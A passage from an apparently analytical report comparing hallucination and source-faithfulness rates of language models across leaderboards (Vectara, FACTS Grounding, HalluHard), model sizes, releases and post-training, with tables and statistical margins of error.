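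The proportions also vary between models. OLMo 7B, a small open model, produced 11 of the 17 additions. When Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 more of its errors, 46% were additions. The sample also includes only errors that GPT-3.5 detected, so any kind of error that GPT-3.5 is worse at detecting would be underrepresented.

The mix of contradictions and additions affects how much an improvement lowers total errors. Suppose that better reading halves contradictions and leaves additions unchanged. Total errors then fall by about 41% with the 83-to-17 mix, but by only 27% with OLMo's mix.

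A true statement can still contradict the source. Vectara suggests testing the open version of HHEM with a source in which Berlin is the capital of France and a summary in which Paris is. HHEM flags the summary, which is correct because a summarizer's task is to report the source.

Whether true additions count as hallucinations can change the ranking of models. When only unwanted hallucinations were counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third among the ten models in FaithBench, with 48% of its summaries affected. Including questionable and benign hallucinations raised its rate to 82.7% and moved it to seventh, while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo swapped first and second place. Claude had added a lot of background that was true or that followed from the text. HHEM is supposed to penalize such additions, but annotators who saw only harmful errors as hallucinations would accept them.

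## What public leaderboards have recorded since 2023

Hallucination rates on public leaderboards have fallen substantially since 2023, but most of the evidence comes from one table, Vectara's first leaderboard. In August 2025, it listed two models from 2023, Google's PaLM 2 at 14.1% and Anthropic's Claude 2 at 17.4%, while the four best entries were between 0.6% and 0.8%. Vectara then replaced the documents, the prompt and the judge, and most rates went up. On leaderboards that started later, some new models do worse than the ones they replaced.

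### Vectara's first dataset

Most of the 1,000 documents came from a public collection of CNN and Daily Mail news stories. Vectara first scored the summaries with HHEM-1.0 and later switched to HHEM-2.1. The August 2025 table uses one judge and the same 831 documents for every model, whether from 2023 or 2025, so comparing old and new models within it is safer than comparing leaderboard snapshots from different years.

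On 831 documents, Claude 2's rate amounts to about 145 flagged summaries and PaLM 2's to about 117. The four best entries had five to seven each: Finix-S1-32B from the Chinese company Ant Group (0.6%), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.7%), Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro (0.8%) and OpenAI's o3-mini (0.8%). HHEM misses many errors, but that is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If Claude 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash made errors equally often, HHEM would have to be about 25 times as likely to detect Claude 2's.

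The improvement varied greatly between developers. The next table gives rates from August 2025 for some of their main models, in order of release.

| Developer | Hallucination rates, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| Google | PaLM 2 14.1%, Gemini Pro 7.7%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 9.1%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 0.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) 2.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 17.4%, Claude 3 Opus 10.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4.4%, Claude 4 Opus 4.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 4.2% |
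| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.9%, GPT-4 1.8%, GPT-4o 1.5%, GPT-4.1 2.0%, GPT-5 1.4% or 4.9% |
| Meta (70 billion parameters) | Llama 2 5.9%, Llama 3 4.1%, Llama 3.1 5.0%, Llama 3.3 4.0% |
| DeepSeek | V2.5 2.4%, V3 3.9%, V3-0324 8.0%, V3.1 5.5% |

Google and Anthropic started with high rates and cut them sharply. OpenAI's rates hardly changed, except for GPT-5, which has two figures, one each for its highest and lowest reasoning settings. Among Meta's models of the same size, the rate fell by about two points in a year and a half, despite a temporary rise. DeepSeek's newest model in the table had more than twice the rate of its oldest. Rates also differed between versions with the same product name. An experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scored 1.1%, and the June version scored 2.6%.

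GPT-3.5 Turbo is the clearest exception to the idea that newer models make fewer source errors. OpenAI introduced it in March 2023, yet only 22 of the roughly 160 entries had a lower rate in August 2025. Those with higher rates included Llama 3.1 405B (3.9%), one of the largest open models, and two leading models of 2025, Claude 4 Opus and xAI's Grok 4 (both 4.8%). Their summaries were only 20% to 30% longer than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but their rates were about two and a half times as high. Vectara identifies the model only as "gpt-3.5-turbo", a name OpenAI used for several successive versions, so the tested version may be newer than March 2023. It still belongs to an older generation than most of the models it beat.

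Short news stories may be too easy to show how much later models improved. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o differ by only three or four flagged summaries, a gap that either chance or a few mistakes by the judge could produce.

Developers could also have tuned their models to this leaderboard, because the articles were public and anyone could download an open version of HHEM and train a model to score well on it. Vectara keeps the articles in its current dataset private to prevent such overfitting.

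### The new dataset of November 2025

By mid-2025, the best models had nearly the same scores on the first leaderboard. The 22 entries ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed by no more than about ten flagged summaries. Vectara cited this clustering when it launched the replacement in November 2025.

The new articles are longer and more varied than the old news stories, and Vectara classed about half of them as highly complex. One comes from a technical manual and explains how the states of 16 pins determine the way a device starts up. The prompt and the judge also changed, and the models' hallucination rates are no longer all calculated on the same set of articles.

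Some models appear on both leaderboards, and their rates did not all rise by the same factor.

| Model | First leaderboard, August 2025 | Current leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% (November 2025) |
| Snowflake Arctic | 3.0% | 4.3% (March 2026) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% (November 2025) |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% or 4.9% | over 10% (November 2025) |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% (November 2025) |

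OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a slightly lower hallucination rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the first leaderboard, but more than three times Flash-Lite's rate on the second. No single conversion can therefore join the two series. For example, Flash-Lite's rate rose by a factor of about 1.1, which would put PaLM 2 at 16% on the new articles. The rate of gpt-oss-120b rose by a factor of more than 4, which would put PaLM 2 at 59% or higher.

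The same problem rules out a direct comparison with newer models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was first listed on the current leaderboard at 13.6%, close to PaLM 2's 14.1% on the old one. PaLM 2 summarized short news stories and was scored by a different judge, so the two figures can't be used to measure Google's progress over those two and a half years.

Lightweight models did well from the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google built for speed and low cost, had the lowest rate when the leaderboard launched, while reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded 10%. In March 2026, Vectara listed GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 series, near the top at 3.1%. With about 7,700 articles, each of these low rates has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points, so the difference between GPT-5.4 nano's 3.1% and Flash-Lite's 3.3% is not statistically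 significant.

### FACTS Grounding from 2024 to 2025

FACTS Grounding has used the same requests throughout, so it avoids one of the difficulties with Vectara's record. FACTS Grounding scores count accurate responses, so higher is better. The largest group of requests (31.6%) asks the model to find facts in a document rather than summarize it.

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding*, which launched the benchmark in December 2024, ranked an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash first among nine models, at 83.6%. A year later, Cheng and colleagues ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first among 15 models on version 2 of the benchmark, at 74.2%. The top score was more than nine points lower even though the models were newer.

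The new judges alone could account for that drop. In their developers' tests, the version 1 judges accepted about 89% of grounded responses on average, and the version 2 judges about 78%. If the judges accepted grounded responses at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model that never made a source error would have scored about 89% in 2024 and 78% in 2025. By this estimate, the best model was five points below the maximum in 2024 and four points below it in 2025. The tests used different sets of responses, so the estimate is too rough to show whether the best models improved.

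Comparing scores only within version 2 avoids the change of judges. The next table shows some of these scores beside those from another benchmark by the same team, which tests how well models answer factual questions from memory.

| Model | Grounding in a document | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
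| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8% | 33.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |

The grounding scores have margins of error of two to three points, so several of the changes between generations are too large to be noise. Claude Opus gained about seven points from version 4.1 to 4.5. Gemini Pro lost about five points from version 2.5 to 3, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. The judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also in the table and may have favoured their own responses, but Jacovi and colleagues found that the version 1 judges did so by only about three points on average.

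Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was less faithful to documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched GPT-5 on documents but scored little more than half as high on memory. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.33, which could be chance in a sample this small. These results fit the view that reading and recall are separate abilities, but they are weak evidence for it because the memory score also depends on how readily a model declines a question it might get wrong.

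### Sources that the model finds itself

Vectara and FACTS Grounding both give the model a document to work from. Many people now use models that search the web and choose their own sources, which can introduce further errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this setting with 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model wrote two follow-up questions for each conversation, and the model under test had to cite sources for its factual claims.

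For every subject except programming, a judge based on GPT-5 mini looks up each cited source and reads the full text where it can. The reference check tests whether the source exists as described, and the content check tests whether it supports the claim. In one example, a model's answer stated that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time, so the claim fails the content check.

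Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions, as shares of the claims they checked.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

A model's content failures are mostly errors of recall when it answers without search, and closer to source errors when it can read something first. Search nearly eliminated invented references, but almost a third of Claude's claims were still not supported by the source it cited.

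Misreading explains only part of that 29.5%. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so some claims may be guesses based on the abstract alone. Claude also cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which Fan and colleagues consider the likely reason for Claude's lower rate. The gap between the two models is therefore weak evidence of which reads more accurately.

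The figure is also a share of claims, while Vectara's is a share of summaries. If each claim had an independent 29.5% chance of failing, 83% of responses with five claims would contain at least one failure. The judge adds some uncertainty too. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of content decisions in a check of just over 120 claims, while two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

Search helped more in some subjects than in others. On legal questions, Claude's overall hallucination rate, which counts either kind of failure, fell from 44.8% to 33.0% with search, but GPT-5.2's rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. Without search, the average rate across the four subjects for OpenAI's models with reasoning fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. That improvement comes mostly from better recall, or from making fewer specific claims when appropriate, and doesn't show that the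 newer model reads documents better.

### Summaries that generalize too far

Summaries of scientific research are another exception to the downward trend. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the research supported. For example, a paper may report that a drug reduced pain in 40 patients over 65, and a summary may turn this into "the drug reduces pain". The summary takes every word from the paper but makes a claim about patients in general, which the paper does not support.

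Newer models tended to overgeneralize scientific findings more than older ones. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek did so in 26% to 73% of cases, even though Peters and Chin-Yee had asked for accuracy. On Vectara's first leaderboard, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had hallucination rates of 1.5% and 4.0%. Models have fewer chances to overgeneralize when they summarize news stories, which mostly report particular events. A judge may also miss the error because the summary contains no wrong name or number. A low hallucination rate on news is therefore poor evidence that a model will preserve the limits of a scientific finding.

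Neither explanation of source errors fits this result well. If better reading alone removed these errors, newer models should have kept more of the qualifications. The rater-verification explanation fits better, because a rater without scientific training might prefer the simpler and bolder sentence. But Peters and Chin-Yee compared finished models, so their data cannot show whether human ratings caused the change.

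### Why release dates cannot identify the cause

On Vectara's first leaderboard, the hallucination rate fell from 14.1% for PaLM 2 to 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Between the two models, Google changed the base model, its training data and the post-training. The fall could result from a better base model, as the mechanistic explanation predicts, or from better feedback, as the rater-verification explanation predicts. These effects cannot be separated using a single figure for each finished model.

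Adding more releases does not separate the effects of model size and post-training, because developers tend to change both at once. A developer with more computing power can train a larger base model, filter its training text more carefully, commission more example responses and run reinforcement learning for longer. Unless the developer publishes results from each stage, each release shows only the combined effect of these changes.

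The leaderboards also contain almost no base models. One of the few exceptions is Phi-2, which Microsoft released without instruction or preference training and which had a 6.7% hallucination rate on Vectara's first leaderboard. Jacovi and colleagues argue that predicting text does not train a model to rely exclusively on a supplied document. If so, post-training would be the main source of improvement. Their leaderboard cannot test this because it doesn't compare models before and after post-training.

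Training on human ratings was evidently not enough by itself to keep hallucination rates low. Anthropic and Meta had already used it for Claude 2 and the Llama 2 chat models, yet Claude 2 had a rate of 17.4% and the smallest Llama 2 chat model had a rate of 11.3%. Later developers may have collected more ratings or asked raters to check sources more carefully, but the leaderboards do not record how raters worked.

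Another possibility is that models became better at following instructions. Fan and colleagues argue that tests that supply a document partly measure whether a model can restrict itself to that document when asked. A model that adds a true detail from memory may have understood the article but ignored the instruction. Supervised fine-tuning on summaries that use only the supplied document could correct this without a stronger base model or raters who notice source errors.

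DeepSeek's V3 and V3-0324 provide a more controlled comparison because they share a base model and differ only in post-training. The hallucination rate roughly doubled, from 3.9% for V3 to 8.0% for V3-0324, although the average summary length fell from 88 words to 79. The leaderboard does not record whether the new example responses or the new rewards caused the increase.

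## Comparing sizes within one model family

The best leaderboard evidence on size comes from comparing models within a family, which one developer trains at several sizes using much the same text and recipe. Comparisons between families mix the effect of size with everything else that developers do differently. For example, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores how closely answers keep to a supplied document, from 0 to 1. Models with more than 70 billion parameters averaged 0.81, and those with 20 billion or fewer averaged 0.61. But the small models ranged from 0.20 for SmolLM2 1.7B to 0.81 for Microsoft's Phi-4, which matched the large-model average.

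Even within a family, models differ in more than size. Developers sometimes train the smaller models on less text or train them to imitate the larger ones. Test conditions can also vary. For example, Vectara ran Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from downloaded files but ran the 405B version through a hosting company.

### Rates by size

The table gives hallucination rates from Vectara's first leaderboard in August 2025. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

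| Family | Hallucination rates, smallest model first |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B 25.2%, 1.5B 15.8%, 3B 7.0%, 7B 2.8%, 14B 4.2%, 32B 3.0%, 72B 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B 3.7%, 1.7B 4.4%, 4B 2.7%, 8B 3.0%, 14B 2.2%, 32B 2.8% |
| Llama 2 | 7B 11.3%, 13B 10.5%, 70B 5.9% |
| Llama 3 | 8B 7.4%, 70B 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B 5.4%, 70B 5.0%, 405B 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B 20.7%, 3B 7.9%, 11B 5.5%, 90B 4.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B 7.0%, 9B 10.1% |
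| Gemma 3 | 1B 5.3%, 4B 3.7%, 12B 2.8%, 27B 3.0% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B 11.1%, 13B 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | nano 2.0%, mini 2.2%, full model 2.0% |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has the most sizes and the clearest curve. Its hallucination rate falls by a factor of nine between 0.5B and 7B, but a further tenfold increase in size brings no improvement. Summary length does not explain the fall, since the summaries from all seven models averaged between 68 and 80 words. Llama 3.2 also improves steeply up to 3B and slowly after that, and Gemma 3 follows the same pattern less steeply.

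Other families show different patterns. Llama 2 improves mainly between 13B and 70B, while Qwen3 hardly improves over a fiftyfold range of sizes. The rates for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano differ by about one flagged summary. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, but it sells mini and nano as the smaller, cheaper versions. In Gemma 2, the larger model has the higher hallucination rate.

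*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) scored models on questions that a set of documents could answer. As in Vectara's test, performance rose steeply at the small sizes, with Llama models of 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B and 405B scoring 12.9, 41.1, 60.0, 75.0 and 79.0 out of 100. Qwen3 again did not improve steadily with size, and its 4B, 14B and 32B models scored 71.0, 60.0 and 74.2. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) also found that the two smallest Qwen2.5 models hallucinated more in summaries than the larger ones, though, like Vectara's test, it relied on HHEM.

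### How large a difference has to be

Some of the gaps in the table are too small to mean anything. If a model's true rate is *p* and the test has *n* documents, then 95% of the time the observed rate will fall within

1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* )

of the true one. For a rate of 3% on 831 documents, this margin is 1.2 points. For a rate of 25%, it is 2.9 points, so the fall from 25.2% to 15.8% in Qwen2.5 is far too large to be chance.

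The hallucination rate rises from 2.8% at 7B to 4.2% at 14B, or from about 23 flagged summaries to about 35. If Vectara had tested the two models on separate sets of documents, the margin of error for the difference would be 1.8 points, which is more than the 1.4 points observed. Chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those among the four largest Qwen2.5 models about one time in five.

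The same calculation weakens the evidence from Llama 3.1. Its 405B model is about 50 times the size of its 8B model, but its hallucination rate is only 1.5 points lower, which is within the margin of 2.0. Llama 2's rate falls by 4.6 points from 13B to 70B, clearly more than the margin of 2.6. Gemma 2's rate rises with size by 3.1 points, just above the margin of 2.7.

Every model summarized the same documents, but these margins are calculated as if the documents were different. A sharper test compares two models by counting only the documents on which exactly one of them fails, since the rest don't favour either model. If Qwen2.5 7B and 14B never failed on the same document, there would be 35 documents on which only the 14B model failed and 23 on which only the 7B model did. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. If they instead failed together on 15 documents,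 their hallucination rates would be the same but the split would be 20 to 8, and chance would produce one at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) counts pairs in this way to compare each model's behaviour on two versions of the same items. Vectara's table gives only overall rates, but the company has released the summaries, so researchers could rescore them and count the overlap. They would still need to allow for the number of comparisons, because seven models form 21 pairs, and about one pair would appear to differ at the 5% level even if all seven models were equally reliable. None of these calculations allows for the judge's mistakes.

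### What human annotators found

HHEM could make hallucination rates falsely appear to fall with model size by missing more of the subtle errors that large models make. Human labels on the Llama 2 chat models provide a check. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had two annotators mark the errors in each response. The annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained an error, and a third review settled cases where their labels differed considerably. The next table shows the share of responses with at least one error, calculated from the published counts.

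| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 943 news articles | 46.0% | 31.3% | 22.5% |
| Answers to 989 questions from supplied passages | 51.6% | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Descriptions of 1,033 businesses from data records | 86.0% | 95.2% | 83.5% |

The hallucination rate for news summaries halves between 7B and 70B. It also roughly halves on Vectara's leaderboard, although the annotators found errors in about four times as many summaries as the leaderboard's automatic judge did. The articles and prompts differed, but for this family the judge's results seem roughly accurate for the relative decline and far too low for the rate itself. Errors per hundred words also fell, from 0.58 to 0.26, so the decline was not just a result of shorter summaries. Niu and colleagues ran the 70B model in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits, which can reduce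 accuracy, so the full model may have done slightly better.

Size did not help in the same way with business descriptions. The 13B model made the most errors, with 1.53 per hundred words against 1.27 for the 7B model. The models wrote each description from a few customer reviews and a structured record of a restaurant or bar, with fields for things like parking and Wi-Fi. They often treated an empty field as a "no". For example, a description might state that a bar has no Wi-Fi when that field is empty, which the annotators counted as an unsupported addition. The models also handled times and other attributes inconsistently.

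#### Errors "regardless of the model's size"

Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical, concluding in *TofuEval* that models make many factual errors in summarizing dialogue, regardless of size. They asked five models for summaries of under 50 words on three topics from each of 100 transcripts of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, and professional linguists checked every sentence. Three of the five models belong to one family, WizardLM, which builds on Meta's first Llama models.

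| Measure | WizardLM 7B | WizardLM 13B | WizardLM 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview summaries with an error | 51.4% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| Interview sentences with an error (main topics) | 29.1% | 17.4% | 14.6% |
| Meeting summaries with an error | 41.0% | 43.6% | 37.2% |
| Meeting sentences with an error (main topics) | 21.3% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Average length, interviews | 44 words | 70 words | 69 words |
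| Average length, meetings | 51 words | 73 words | 66 words |

As the WizardLM models get larger, the share of summaries with an error shows no steady trend, but the share of sentences with an error falls by half for interviews and by about a third for meetings. The larger models wrote longer summaries, which gave them more chances to make an error. Tang and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.18) between length and errors, but they calculated it across all five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote longer interview summaries than WizardLM 7B and made far fewer errors. Within the WizardLM family, length is still a plausible reason why the share of summaries with an error doesn't fall steadily.

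The sample is also small. Each summary-level rate is based on about 150 summaries and has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect of model size.

Its results for minor topics, which the transcripts barely mentioned, are harder to explain away. In interview summaries, 27.2% of sentences contained an error at both 13B and 30B. In meeting summaries, the rate was 25.4% at 13B and 26.2% at 30B. Tang and colleagues found that models filled in missing information from their own knowledge. Better reading does little to prevent this when the transcript has so little on the topic.

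### Two small models a generation apart

Qwen2.5-0.5B hallucinated in 25.2% of its summaries (about 209) and Qwen3-0.6B in 3.7% (about 31). The newer model has only about a fifth more parameters. Its summaries are slightly shorter, at 65 words compared with 73, but that could explain only a small part of the difference. Vectara switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so extra reasoning is not the cause.

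Alibaba changed several parts of the training between the two generations:

- **Pretraining data.** Alibaba reported 18 trillion tokens of text for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3 the figure was 36 trillion, as Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, note.
- **Distillation.** Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models, up to 14B, to imitate its larger ones. In distillation, a small model learns from a large model's responses and from the probabilities that the large model gives to each possible next token. These carry more information than the finished text alone.
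- **Post-training.** Qwen2.5 went through supervised fine-tuning on more than a million examples, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. For the smaller Qwen3 models, distillation largely took the place of this sequence.

Training on twice as much text could make a base model better at reading without making it larger, which would fit the mechanistic explanation. Distillation could pass on habits that the large model learned from human ratings, even if no rater saw a response from the small one. The rater-verification explanation would then remain possible. Alibaba made these changes together, so the two leaderboard rates cannot show how much each contributed.

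The generations differ mainly in their small models. The rate fell from 15.8% to 4.4% at 1.5B to 1.7B and from 7.0% to 2.7% at 3B to 4B, but barely changed at 7B to 8B, going from 2.8% to 3.0%. Distillation would produce this pattern, because small models can gain the most from a larger teacher. But distillation is evidently not enough to ensure a low rate, since Meta also used outputs from larger models to train Llama 3.2 1B, which still hallucinated in 20.7% of its summaries.

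Google's small models also improved from one generation to the next. On Vectara's first leaderboard, Gemma 1.1 2B had a hallucination rate of 27.8%, Gemma 2 2B had 7.0%, and Gemma 3 1B, at half the size, had 5.3%. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions on a phone for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its source-error rate was 6.3% to 6.7% with Gemma 3n E4B, depending on the prompt, and 2.6% to 3.6% with Gemma 4 E4B, which is in the same size class. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters was hardly more faithful than the newer Gemma, with rates from about 1% to 3.7%.

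Post-training can make a large difference to hallucination rates even when developers start from nearly the same base model. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* promoted the company's Neural Chat, a version of Mistral-7B trained further with DPO. On an early version of Vectara's leaderboard, Neural Chat had a hallucination rate of 2.8%, slightly below GPT-4's 3%. By August 2025, GPT-4 had the lower rate, at 1.8% against Neural Chat's 2.6%. Mistral's own instruction-following 7B model is a better comparison for Neural Chat, and its rate was 9.5%. Its summaries were longer (98 words against 61), but its rate per hundred words was still more than twice Neural Chat's.

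Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of capability. The mechanistic explanation concerns how well a model reads, so similar hallucination rates across Qwen3's sizes do not refute it if the small models learned to read short news stories nearly as well as the large ones. Harder tests suggest that the small models still read less well in general. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, asked 39 models questions about supplied passages, some of which required combining several facts. When the passage contained the answer, Qwen3-0.6B gave it 55% of the time and Qwen3-32B 78%.

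Recall from memory also kept improving with size. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3's base models recalled 28% of a set of facts at 0.6B and 64% at 14B. Qwen3-0.6B thus summarizes short articles almost as faithfully as much larger models while recalling far fewer facts. We would expect this gap if summarizing depends more on reading than on recall.

### Documents that conflict with stored knowledge

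A larger model has also memorized more, so it could be more likely to answer from memory instead of from the document. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested this with school science questions and invented passages that support a false answer. One passage explains at length that branches float because wood is magnetic. The prompt told the models to use only the information in the passage. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly with no passage, but gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People gave the passage's answer 95% of the time on a sample.

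Within families, larger models mostly did better on Ming and colleagues' other two tests, although the researchers concluded that larger models are not necessarily more faithful. When a passage lacked the answer, Llama 3.1 detected this 38.8% of the time at 8B and 49.1% at 70B, and Gemma 2 improved from 50.7% at 9B to 54.8% at 27B. When a passage supported two different answers, Llama 3.1 detected the conflict 37.2% of the time at 8B and 56.3% at 70B, while Gemma 2 fell from 27.1% at 9B to 24.9% at 27B.

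Other studies have found that larger models can be less faithful to passages in the prompt that contain false statements. *Context-DPO* (2024) reported that Llama 2 chat was less faithful to such passages at 13B than at 7B. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory.

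Part of that correlation arises because a small model that has never learned who wrote a book has no memorized answer to give, so it follows the prompt by default. The correlation was 0.81 for book authors, where the smallest models recalled nothing, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which most of the models could recall.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by testing each model only on facts it already knew. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models still accepted false statements less often than smaller ones, so missing knowledge does not fully explain the effect. Qwen3 models accepted them at a high and fairly constant rate across sizes. Fouilhé and colleagues, however, found that size had a stronger effect in Qwen3 than in any other family they tested. The wording of the question may explain the disagreement,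 since in their experiments it changed a single model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points.

These results may not carry over to summaries. A model is often right to reject a one-line claim that London is the capital of Poland, but a summarizer has to report what a full document contains. Fouilhé and colleagues found that all 31 models followed a false claim more often when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens supported it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), five models given only a contradicting document followed it at least 95% of the time in nearly every condition. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts with stored knowledge hurt performance on every type of task except those that need no such knowledge, and summarizing a news story needs little. The direction of the effect is also in dispute. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark,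 ConflictBank, in which conflicting evidence could sway larger models more easily.

#### Reading better without adding less

Answering a question when the passage does not contain the answer is the closest parallel to adding an unsupported claim to a summary. Zhang and colleagues tested each question twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with a version that lacked the key information. They told the models to answer only from the passage and to say "I don't know" otherwise. The table gives some of their averages, with thinking switched off for Qwen3.

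| Model | Correct when the passage contains the answer | Answers anyway when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.1% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.2% | 37.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.3% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.2% | 29.2% |

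The first column mostly rises with size, but the second does not fall steadily. In Qwen3, unsupported answers become rarer up to 8B and then more common again. Gemma 2 9B gives more unsupported answers than Gemma 2 2B, which may be related to the 9B model's higher hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard. In most families, larger models were also more likely to give the true answer when the passage lacked it, so they must have drawn on memory. The equivalent in summarization would be writing "COVID-19" in the summary of an article that never names the disease.

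Fabrication rates on long documents also vary irregularly with model size. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked models about people and things that did not appear in the documents. Llama 3.1 invented answers to 40.0% of these questions at 8B, 49.5% at 70B and 26.5% at 405B. Results differed more between families than between sizes, and every model tested from Zhipu AI's GLM family did well.

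This pattern fits the earlier suggestion that as models grow, they produce fewer contradictions but add more material from memory. However, the pattern comes from question answering. To test it on summaries, researchers would have to label contradictions and unsupported additions separately for each model size in a family.

### Slopes among post-trained models

If the mechanistic explanation is right, base models should make fewer source errors as they get larger. We can't test this with the model families on Vectara's leaderboard, because all but a few of the models, such as Phi-2, have had post-training. All the models in RAGTruth and TofuEval have had it too, and Ming and colleagues left base models out of FaithEval because they did much worse in early trials.

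Suppose every Qwen2.5 base model hallucinated in 30% of its summaries. Post-training might still work better on the larger models, because they learn more from the same examples and follow instructions more closely. The post-trained models could then have rates of 25%, 16%, 7% and 3%, close to the actual rates between 0.5B and 7B. The same rates could arise if the base models improved with size and post-training had little effect. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to give the base model at each size a few worked examples and score it on the same documents as its post-trained version.

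## Comparing base and post-trained models of the same size

Hallucination leaderboards mostly leave out base models because a base model given only an instruction often doesn't follow it. A high hallucination rate could then mean that the model summarized the article inaccurately or that it didn't write a summary at all. A low rate can also mislead, because a model that only repeats the article's opening sentences doesn't hallucinate.

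A model can misread the article and ignore the instruction in the same response. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked the base version of GPT-3 to summarize an article about a Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000. The model wrote three sentences and then an irrelevant question about the article's main idea. One of the sentences contradicted the article by calling the bag the most expensive in the world.

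Researchers can use few-shot prompting to make a base model more likely to write a summary, but the model may also imitate any faults in the examples. Alternatively, they can use a *likelihood test*, which doesn't require the model to write anything. They supply a faithful and an unfaithful summary and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. This test works equally well with base and post-trained models, but it doesn't show what either would write.

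### GPT-3 with and without examples

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* is by a different group) used the first remedy. They tested ten models on 100 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 100 from XSum, the collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that Maynez and colleagues had used. Six of the models form three pairs: GPT-3 at 350 million, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and an "Instruct" version of each, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

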